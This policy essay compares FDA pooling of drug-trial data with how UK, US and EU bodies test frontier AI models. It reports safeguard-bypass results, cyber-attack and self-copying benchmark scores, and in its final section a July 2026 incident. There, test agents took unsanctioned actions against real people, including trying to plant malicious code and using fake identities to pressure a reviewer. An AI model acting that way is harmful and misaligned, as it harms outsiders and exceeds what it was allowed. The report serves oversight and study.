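Reviewers who see many applications can also spot mistakes that firms keep repeating. Several companies had failed to predict how the human body would break down their drugs. Some found out in expensive trials, and others had to withdraw drugs already on sale. The FDA recommended a laboratory test on human cells that lets firms discard such compounds early, and by 2004 it considered failures from drug interactions far less likely. It also searched its databases for molecular fragments associated with toxic effects and built software to flag them in new compounds.

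Regulators usually pass lessons like these to firms through guidance documents. The FDA found that medical devices in areas with guidance were almost twice as likely to win approval after the initial review, and that approval took a third less time. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of guidance, because an agency is more likely to write it for fields it already understands, where approval would be easier anyway.

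Finally, a regulator can arrange studies that are too large for any one firm. Researchers suspected that digital mammography was more accurate than film, but a convincing test needed 40,000 patients, more than any one manufacturer could manage. The FDA proposed that four companies each study 10,000 patients under the same protocol. The US National Cancer Institute agreed to run the trial and shared the cost with the companies. Each firm could use the results for its own machine, and the combined data could settle whether digital was more accurate than film. Because the FDA planned the pooling before anyone collected the data, it avoided much of the trouble it had in the antidepressant case, where every company had counted events in its own way.

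The FDA published *Innovation or Stagnation* in March 2004, a month after the date on Mosholder's memo, partly to argue for a larger role for the agency. The report openly lists future opportunities that the agency had not yet taken up, including an analysis of what the growing number of drug trials in children had collectively shown.

### The case for regulators as holders of knowledge

Legal scholars have given a more general reason to want an agency in this position. As Eisenberg (2005) puts it in *The Problem of New Uses*, drug companies "make money by selling drugs, not by selling information". A trial with good results raises a drug's sales. A trial with bad results can be just as useful to society, but the benefit goes to patients, insurers and the makers of competing drugs, while the company that paid for the trial only loses by it.

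Her main example is Vioxx, a painkiller that earned Merck $2.5 billion a year. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a trial testing whether the drug could prevent colon polyps showed that it increased the risk of serious heart problems. An FDA scientist estimated that about 27,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003 could have been avoided if doctors had prescribed other drugs. The finding was very valuable to the public, but it cut Merck's market value by $26.8 billion.

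Sales of Celebrex, a rival drug of the same type, rose at first as patients switched to it. A few months later, the US National Institutes of Health suspended its use in a large trial because data suggested similar heart risks, and prescriptions dropped sharply. This is relevant to pooling because bad news about one product is a reason to look harder at similar ones, but a company has no commercial reason to pay for trials that would produce such news.

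Eisenberg concludes that the FDA gets trials done most effectively "simply by demanding it" as a condition of approval. Eisenberg (2007) goes further in *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy*, treating drug regulation mainly as a way to get firms to provide information, though most people see it as a way to keep unsafe products off the market. In a 2025 *Yale Law Journal* article, Syed similarly separates knowledge of a chemical compound from knowledge of whether it is safe and effective in people, and argues that the trial data drive the economics of the industry.

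Kapczynski sees the FDA's central job as "to generate and validate information about medicines". She explains that competitors don't do this for each other because a firm that exposed a flaw in a rival's drug would pay for the whole study but share the extra sales with every other rival. She also stresses how much work it takes to check a file. An executive at Lilly told Congress that one recent application, for a single use of a drug, ran to 417,000 pages. After doctors raised concerns about the diabetes drug Avandia, FDA staff went through the side-effect forms from its trial by hand, collected more data on hundreds of participants, and found deaths that nobody had recorded.

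These arguments are persuasive, but most of them explain only why a regulator should make each firm test its own product and then check the results, not why it should pool results across firms.

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, comes closer to an argument about accumulated knowledge. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), which Kapczynski quotes, he calls the agency "a setter of standards for technological, scientific, economic, and cultural development in medicine". FDA officials, for instance, devised the familiar phases of clinical trials. An agency can set standards like that for an industry only if it sees the work of the whole industry.

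Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI. The AI Now Institute believes that the FDA "catalyzed and organized an entire field of expertise", and that its documentation requirements alone would be a major improvement for AI. It quotes the lawyer Andrew Tutt, who proposed an "FDA for algorithms" because, he argued, complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms, whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The institute also criticises the AI industry's preferred form of testing, red-teaming, which involves trying to make a system misbehave. Companies choose the measures and procedures themselves, so regulators have no common standard for comparing the results.

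*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, would fix this by having the regulator specify what a model must satisfy before release. The developer would then plan experiments to meet each requirement, which would also make the files easier to compare. The proposal counts the small number of frontier models as an advantage because it keeps the regulator's task manageable, but it is a handicap for pooling. In the table above, going from nine other files to three raises the standard error from 0.18 to 0.26 when products are alike, and hardly changes it when they are not.

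Carpenter has been more cautious. He and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are uncertain.

### The case against

Kapczynski wrote partly to answer Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who would take away the FDA's power to ban drugs. He argues that if the agency's job is to evaluate evidence, trade associations and nonprofit organisations can do it too, and the FDA should compete with them.

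Kapczynski replies that private reviewers can't get the evidence. About half of completed clinical trials are never published, and only the FDA can demand the unpublished ones. The Cochrane group, a respected nonprofit that combines trial results, first published a largely positive review of the flu drug Tamiflu. It then spent four years trying to get the unpublished data from the manufacturer, Roche. Once it had the data, it reversed its conclusion.

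This answers Epstein as long as the data stay secret. But according to Kapczynski's notes, Epstein supports publishing trade secrets that people need to evaluate serious health risks. If Congress required that, universities and insurers could combine different companies' files themselves. The FDA would still have more than 1,000 staff in its new-drugs office and the power to make a company answer questions, but its advantage in pooling would be much smaller.

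Another objection is that a file contains only what somebody wrote down. After ten years on a family of compounds, scientists know which results look wrong and which shortcuts fail, but little of that gets into an application. The FDA also sees a drug only when a company wants to test it in people, so a compound that failed in the laboratory may never appear in its records. The agency can gain some of this know-how by hiring from industry, but the AI Now Institute regards the movement of staff between the FDA and the companies as one of the agency's persistent problems, because officials may go easy on future employers. An AI testing institute that recruits from the leading developers would face the same trade-off.

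Regulators also cannot pool data that no firm collected. Merck's scientists worried early on that Vioxx might affect the heart, according to Kapczynski, but none of the studies Merck ran to get the drug approved were designed to evaluate that risk. Eisenberg cites press reports of an internal email in which a Merck scientist suggested keeping patients at high risk of heart problems out of a study, so that the difference between the groups "would not be evident". If all the makers of a type of drug exclude the patients most likely to be harmed, the combined file will make the drugs look safer than they are, even if it is large.

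Kapczynski draws the opposite lesson from Vioxx. When Merck sought approval for another use, it had to run new trials and came under pressure to study heart problems properly. She is right that regulation eventually produced the evidence, but it did so by requiring new trials, five years after the drug went on sale. The existing files would not have been enough, however the FDA combined them.

Old files also lose value as products change. A drug is the same molecule in its tenth year on the market as in its first, so a trial from 1995 can still inform a decision in 2005. But the AI Now Institute points out that AI systems change after release, through updates and the data that flow into them. New generations may differ even more. *Certified Safe* reports that by 2024 developers had been increasing training computation more than fourfold every year, and that some abilities had appeared in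 sudden jumps. A regulator that predicted the next model's abilities from a file on earlier ones could be badly wrong.

In terms of the formula, the new model no longer comes from the same family as the old ones, so the prediction needs an extra allowance for drift, which testing more of last year's models won't reduce. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's abilities at several points during training, which needs no other developer's data. Knowledge about testing methods should stay useful longer than test results. If testers learn that a certain kind of test underestimates what models can do, they can use this for years after the scores have become irrelevant.

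An agency may also not use its knowledge well. The public blames a regulator for the people a drug harms after approval, but rarely notices those who die waiting for a drug the regulator delayed. A Hoover Institution essay argues that the FDA should ask whether the information it wants is worth the money and delay. Another, from the Federalist Society, claims that the agency demands extraordinarily expensive trials to improve its statistics, which delays better drugs and makes them more expensive.

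Pooling could make this worse, since an archive of past problems gives reviewers more reasons to ask for another study. It could also help, as it did when it removed the need for a placebo group in blood pressure trials. Neither essay's complaint is specific to pooling, but both are reminders that getting more information has drawbacks.

Other critics fear that the FDA is too close to the industry. The AI Now Institute notes that companies' fees help fund the FDA's reviews and that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to those companies. Aaron (2026) observes in *Innovation Politics at the FDA* that because drug companies are so central to developing medicines, people can portray a challenge to them as an attack on patients. An agency under that pressure may be slow to look for a harm shared by many products, because finding one would upset the whole industry.

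Outsiders could correct for either bias if they could check the agency's work. Eisenberg criticises the secrecy the FDA enforces over trial data, and Kapczynski adds that the agency has released most of the data it holds only after long lawsuits, if at all. In the antidepressant case, the FDA cancelled its reviewer's presentation of a pooled finding, and nobody without access to the files could have repeated his count.

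## What regulators are given: drug submissions and AI model access

A drug company must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA before it gives a new drug to anyone in the United States. The application includes the drug's chemistry, the animal results and a plan for the first trial. The trial can start after 30 days if the FDA doesn't object.

During the trials, federal regulations give the sponsor 15 days to report a side effect that is serious, unexpected and possibly due to the drug, and seven days if it was fatal or life-threatening. With each report, the sponsor must identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse what they mean together. The sponsor must also report the findings of any study, including a pooled analysis, that suggests a significant risk to people taking the drug, even if someone else ran the study.

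Every sponsor has to combine the evidence about its own drug, but only the FDA gets safety reports from all sponsors. Suppose three companies with similar drugs each report one unexplained case of liver failure. Each company might reasonably attribute its case to chance, but an FDA reviewer who has seen all three has reason to look for more. The reports can't prove much more than that, because they describe individual patients and have no comparison group.

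### The application for approval

When the trials are over, the sponsor must report the ones that went badly as well as the ones that went well. The regulations require it to describe all relevant safety information it has obtained from any source, including trials of the drug for other uses, sales experience in other countries and unpublished papers. It must also submit tables of each patient's data from the main trials. For every patient who died or dropped out because of a side effect, it must include the full case report form, on which the trial's doctors recorded what happened. The FDA can ask for more of these forms.

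The application also contains an integrated summary of safety, in which the sponsor combines the safety data from all its trials of the drug. For a drug intended for long-term use in a condition that isn't life-threatening, international guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people take it before approval, at least 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year.

If a reaction has probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A company whose file shows no cases in 1,500 patients can therefore be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1 in 500. Pooling nine such files would lower that limit to about 1 in 4,500, if the nine drugs carry the same risk.

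The regulations require the sponsor to consider epidemiological studies of related drugs in its summary. But the sponsor usually can't include competitors' unpublished trials because it doesn't have access to them.

The FDA first takes 60 days to check whether an application is complete enough to review, and can refuse to review it if not. It then aims to decide on a new compound within ten months, or six months for a drug that gets priority. The sponsor sends a safety update four months after it applies.

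The law lets the FDA reject a drug because the company's tests were inadequate, even if reviewers haven't shown that the drug is dangerous. This matters for pooling because a reviewer who suspects a risk shared by several drugs can ask the next applicant for a missing analysis, and the applicant can't sell its drug until the FDA is satisfied.

### A common format for trial data

Pooling is slow if every company arranges its data differently. For trials that began after 17 December 2016, sponsors must submit data in formats developed by the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), a nonprofit organisation. The basic format sorts a trial into tables with fixed names and columns. The table for side effects has one row per event, with columns like these (the entries are invented):

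| Column | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| USUBJID | The patient's unique identifier | 014-0072 |
| AETERM | The event in the trial doctor's words | Took extra pills after argument |
| AEDECOD | The matching term from a standard dictionary | Intentional overdose |
| AESER | Whether the event was serious | Y |
| AESTDTC | The date it began | 2019-03-14 |

Another table lists each patient's treatment group. To pool nine companies' trials, an analyst can stack the nine side-effect tables, use the patient identifiers to add the treatment groups, and count the side effects in each group. The standard dictionary, MedDRA, includes lists of terms for topics such as suicide and self-injury, so everyone can run the same search. In 2003, the companies had to search their own databases for word fragments, and the Columbia specialists then reclassified the results by hand.

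CDISC would have made the first of those jobs much easier, but probably not the second. Someone still has to decide whether "took extra pills after argument" describes an overdose or a mistake. In the journal article on Study 329, the paroxetine trial, most of the suicidal events were labelled "emotional lability", and the format would allow that label in the AEDECOD column. With CDISC, though, a suspicious reviewer can read the doctor's own words in the next column. If a trial's staff never asked patients about suicidal thoughts, the data won't include them.

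### What a developer gives a testing institute

FDA reviewers work mainly from trials that the drug company ran. UK AISI and CAISI get access to the AI model itself and run their own tests, so the developer can't leave bad results out of those tests.

But the institutes have no right to any of this access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving UK AISI such a right would take legislation. The American center, CAISI, relies on agreements. Its early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they left out other frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the results. In 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed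 more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

Unreleased models are valuable for pooling because an institute that tests models that never go on sale may know about problems that rival developers have no way to discover. The FDA's claim to special knowledge similarly rests partly on having seen the drugs that failed. However, AI developers choose which unreleased models to share, whereas a drug sponsor has to disclose its failed trials of a drug it wants approved.

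Developers also decide whether testers get a model with its safeguards. According to CAISI, they frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. In 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models that would not refuse harmful requests, along with unpublished details of how its safeguards worked. Weakening or removing safeguards lets testers measure what a model can do, since a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Tests with the safeguards on show how much of that ability an ordinary user could use. An analyst comparing two developers' models has to know which versions the testers used, because differences in the results may come from the safeguards rather than the models' abilities.

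Testers usually send tasks to a model on the developer's servers and record its answers. The developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified government facilities, but CAISI did not say in its announcement whether developers must hand over the weights for those tests.

In 2003, Mosholder used reports that drug companies had already filed to investigate a new question. An AI institute may not be able to do the same, because its access runs through the developer's servers and can end. The institute keeps the records of its own tests, but it can't run a new test on an unreleased model once the developer has switched the model off. It can return to a model that is on sale, though normally with the safeguards on, and only until the developer retires it.

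An institute also can't demand the training data or the results of the developer's internal tests. Developers publish some of those results when they release a model, but they choose which ones. This puts the institute closer to someone reading about drug trials in journals than to an FDA reviewer, who can require unpublished results.

Developers can share much more when they want to. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave four private evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, what it called "deep access". Depending on the evaluation, they may receive versions of models saved during training, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems, and may talk with the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is closer to a drug file than anything the government institutes are known to get by default. But the Associated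 Press notes that developers can limit such evaluators' access or stop using them. A private evaluator also can't compel other developers to provide the same material.

Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running tests, is the nearest equivalent to CDISC in AI testing. It records each test in a standard form, including the task, the model's answers and the score. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. If two institutes run the same Inspect test with the same settings, they can put their results in one table without recoding. But Inspect doesn't require developers to submit their own test results in that form, or at all.

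The institutes also differ in how much testing they can afford. The Associated Press puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. A drug sponsor pays for its own trials, and the FDA checks them. The American center pays its own staff to run tests, so each new model adds to its workload even if the developer cooperates fully.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks.

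The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark (a set of tests whose content is secret) and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies. They can then give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before their planned release to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

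The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no consequence if a model does badly, and it states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory license, clearance or permit for new models.

The order also covers only cyber abilities, so other tests, such as whether a model can help with biological weapons, still depend on the separate agreements with CAISI. The order doesn't name that center, but it gives a consulting role to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the center's parent institute. The cyber results may therefore end up at the NSA and the other results at the Commerce Department, and the government would have to combine the two sets of files before it could pool information across developers.

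A White House official said the agencies finished the voluntary framework on time in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether developers also have to provide documents, or whether testers may use what they learn from one developer's model when they examine another's.

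In theory, the arrangement would suit pooling, since a single agency would apply the same benchmark to every participating developer's most capable models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This is especially serious for pooled results, because a flaw in a common benchmark would distort every developer's score. The article proposes that government-funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards, with federal agencies still making the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers.

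The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding so much model detail and cyber-threat data would be an attractive target for attackers. It also expects that participating companies may face harder questions about their models' design, training data and internal testing. That would be a burden for the companies, but it may be the most useful part of the scheme for a regulator trying to understand several models at once.

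### The request to keep new models from UK AISI

In autumn 2026, UK AISI lost access to some new models before release, apparently because the American government wanted to test them first.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had let similar American bodies test the model but had not let UK AISI do so. UK AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received access. He also said that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

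The restricted launch made the loss worse. An institute that does not get to test a model before release can usually buy access afterwards like any other customer, but Anthropic did not put Mythos 5.1 on general sale.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. GPT-6 Astra could fit that policy if American testers finished early enough for the British to test it before release.

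LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos, but Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave no explanation. Earlier in the year, the US government had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Most later accounts rest on this one report. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* attributes the news to the Telegraph, and neither the companies nor Trump's spokespersons immediately commented. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote, citing the Telegraph, that UK AISI had regained access after 17 days. That figure counts from the Politico report to the Telegraph report, so the actual interruption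 may have been longer.

Better evidence comes from a later test, in which UK AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off and published the results, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. OpenAI said the institute used a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. So UK AISI seems to be getting OpenAI's models early again. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic has resumed early access too, or whether American agencies still go first.

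The reported reversal lets American developers share models with UK AISI without going against the White House, but it gives the institute no right to access, so developers can still decline. Refusals are a bigger problem for pooling here than they would be in medicine, because only a handful of companies make frontier models. If one of five developers declined, the institute would lose a fifth of its evidence.

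### Duties in the EU and the American states

The EU has gone furthest towards requiring developers to submit a file. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and provide it to the AI Office on request, with some exemptions for open-source models. The documentation covers the model's design, training process, data sources and computing power. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the models for dangerous weaknesses, and document the methods and results.

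Developers provide this documentation only on request, so the AI Office doesn't automatically receive a complete file for each model. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 partly makes up for this. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to report to the AI Office on each new model that may pose systemic risk, explaining what risks they found and what they did about them, generally by the time they release the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to follow the Act, but the AI Office may have to work harder to get equivalent information from it.

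Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model if it can't get the answers it needs from the documents or if it suspects a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access through the developer's servers or by other technical means, including access to the source code. No other body described here has a comparable legal right to test a developer's model. The Commission could put the same questions to every developer and run the same test on every model. But the Act contains no waiting period, so a model could be on sale for months before anyone at the AI Office examines it.

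American states have mostly required disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, which outsiders otherwise learn very little about.

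Anyone who downloads these reports could pool them, which is an advantage over drug files. But developers write them in their own terms and may remove trade secrets. The law doesn't require developers to give the state a model to test or to have an outside audit, though they must explain how they use outside evaluators. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In November 2026, California's government proposed going further, with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

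New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The office could compare the filings it receives from all developers, though the comparison will depend on what they choose to write.

Congress may override the states before that happens. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would replace state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. In the House, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that one of the Act's sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one.

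The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, is the proposal closest to drug approval. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, before release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

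If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead. Under America's 1938 drug act, an application similarly took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, but Congress removed that default in 1962. Such a deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but it also makes pooling harder, since reviewers who have to finish within weeks will have little time to compare a new model with earlier ones.

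The table compares the arrangements in force in late 2026.

| | FDA drug file | US model access | UK model access | EU duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every new drug that a company wants to sell in the US | Developers that agree; the June 2026 order covers only models above a secret cyber threshold | Developers that agree | General-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations |
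| Content | Patient-level data and all relevant safety information, good or bad | The model, often with safeguards reduced or removed | The model, sometimes without safeguards | Documents on request; model reports from companies that signed the code; the model itself if the Commission demands it |
| Format | CDISC tables for trials begun since December 2016 | The government's own tests, including a classified cyber benchmark | UK AISI's own tests, using Inspect | Written documents, with no common format for test data |
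| Time | Reports throughout the trials, then usually 8 to 12 months of review | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, under the order; otherwise by agreement | By agreement | No waiting period before release |
| Power to refuse | Yes, including for inadequate tests | None under the order or the agreements | None | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

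## What AI testing institutes have learned from several labs' models

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is the closest thing to a pooled analysis of frontier models. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. In most of these tests, UK AISI had a model attempt each task ten times, then averaged the success rates across all the tasks in a set.

The main charts show the best score any model had reached by each date, whereas Mosholder averaged across nine drugs to estimate a typical effect. Best scores are useful to a government that wants to know what the most dangerous model can do, but they don't show how much developers differ. They also tend to be slightly too high. If three models are equally good and their scores have independent standard errors of five percentage points, the best score will be about four points too high on average.

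UK AISI named no models or companies in these results, explaining that it wanted to illustrate trends, not compare developers. It may also have wanted to keep developers' goodwill. An institute without legal powers depends on it, because a developer that fears a bad public ranking can stop sharing its models.

| Tasks | Earlier result | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with 1–3 years' experience | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
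| Software tasks that take a human at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above them |
| Advice on failed laboratory experiments | Below experts until mid-2024 | Almost 90% above them |

The biology experts scored only 38% on the open-ended questions, so a model whose score was 60% higher got about 61%. In 2025, UK AISI also tested the first model that could complete a cyber task at the level of an expert with ten years' experience.

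A single developer could have found much of this by testing its own models and buying access to its rivals'. Biology would have been harder to test, because the public version of a rival's model might refuse questions used to measure the danger.

### Safeguards that fail unevenly

UK AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In tests on biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to get past the safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The effort needed also varied widely among recent models from different developers. Safeguards were generally weaker outside biology, and weaker still for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

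More capable models weren't reliably better protected. Differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

No developer was in a good position to find this out alone. A developer could discover that its own safeguards failed after ten minutes, but not whether a competitor's would have lasted all day. Spending hours attacking a competitor's product could also get the developer's accounts banned.

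Only part of the finding carries over to new models. If testers had beaten 20 systems out of 20, they could be 95% confident of beating at least 86% of similar systems. But they couldn't predict how long the next one would take to beat, because developers differ so much. In the earlier formula, t is large, so each new model needs its own test.

### How fast cyber ability is growing

Since then, UK AISI has published more results that name the models, mostly on cyberattacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which it published in May 2026, measures models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a chosen reliability, here 80%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes.

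In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing by a factor of 5.9 a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and UK AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

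Before those two models arrived, the estimate did not depend much on any one model. Leaving out any single one gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The tasks are a bigger weakness. Only six of them take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the whole set and relied on estimates for the rest.

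A developer that tested only its own models would have had few data points from which to estimate a trend. But METR, a private nonprofit, also tests models from several developers, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. So finding this trend required testing models from several companies, but a government probably didn't have to do the testing.

### Anthropic and OpenAI models on the same network

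UK AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

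Anthropic's apparent lead could easily be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time if the two models were equally good. The sample-size formula from the earlier section suggests that testers would need about 40 runs per model to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 30% one. A full-length run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two other Anthropic models, cost about $85. At that price, 40 runs would cost $3,400, so an institute could remove most of this uncertainty fairly cheaply.

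A comparison between developers depends partly on when each one handed over its model, and more test runs wouldn't settle which version to test. Anthropic first gave UK AISI an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The newer version did better and completed a cyber range that no model had solved before.

UK AISI has since built harder ranges. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately built attack path. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. The typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A router error gave the models an easier start than UK AISI intended, and the network had no human defenders.

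All three models are OpenAI's, so the test shows only one company's progress. Infosecurity Magazine describes the new models as far more capable than Mythos Preview, but the Mythos result it mentions comes from an April test on a different network, The Last Ones. Comparing the two results can't show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic, or by how much.

### Two institutes test the same Chinese model

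In July 2026, the British and American institutes both published assessments of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several cyber ranges. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it, on the ranges. In 2025, the best open-weight models had been six to ten months behind the frontier.

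CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different cyber tests and also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6. The agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one institute's tests produced the result.

CAISI can't simply average scores when models have taken tests of different difficulty, much as Mosholder couldn't simply add up events from different trials. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In its simplest form, on CAISI's scale, the odds that a model with ability a solves a task of difficulty b are

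10^((a − b)/400).

A model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving any given task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI can also use the method to estimate a missing score from a model's results on other tasks, as it did for DeepSeek's V4 Pro on one cyber test.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. CAISI had never published its coding test, PortBench, so no developer could have trained on the answers. The table shows scores on PortBench and two public tests.

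| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (coding, unpublished) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics, public) | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

GLM-5.2 is much further behind on PortBench, the secret test, than on the public ones, and CAISI found it significantly weaker there than even Opus 4.6. The larger gap doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on public tests, because PortBench may be harder. But it shows the value of a tester that has its own private questions and no product to sell.

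CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and buy access to Opus, so a competitor could have made most of these comparisons. But a competitor's findings would have been less credible, and CAISI tested the American models' abilities on versions with some safeguards turned off.

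### The 122 runs of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system running a cyber test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had run one challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, AI agents (models working through a task on their own) took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

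Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm outside the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
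|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five others combined | 44 | 0 |
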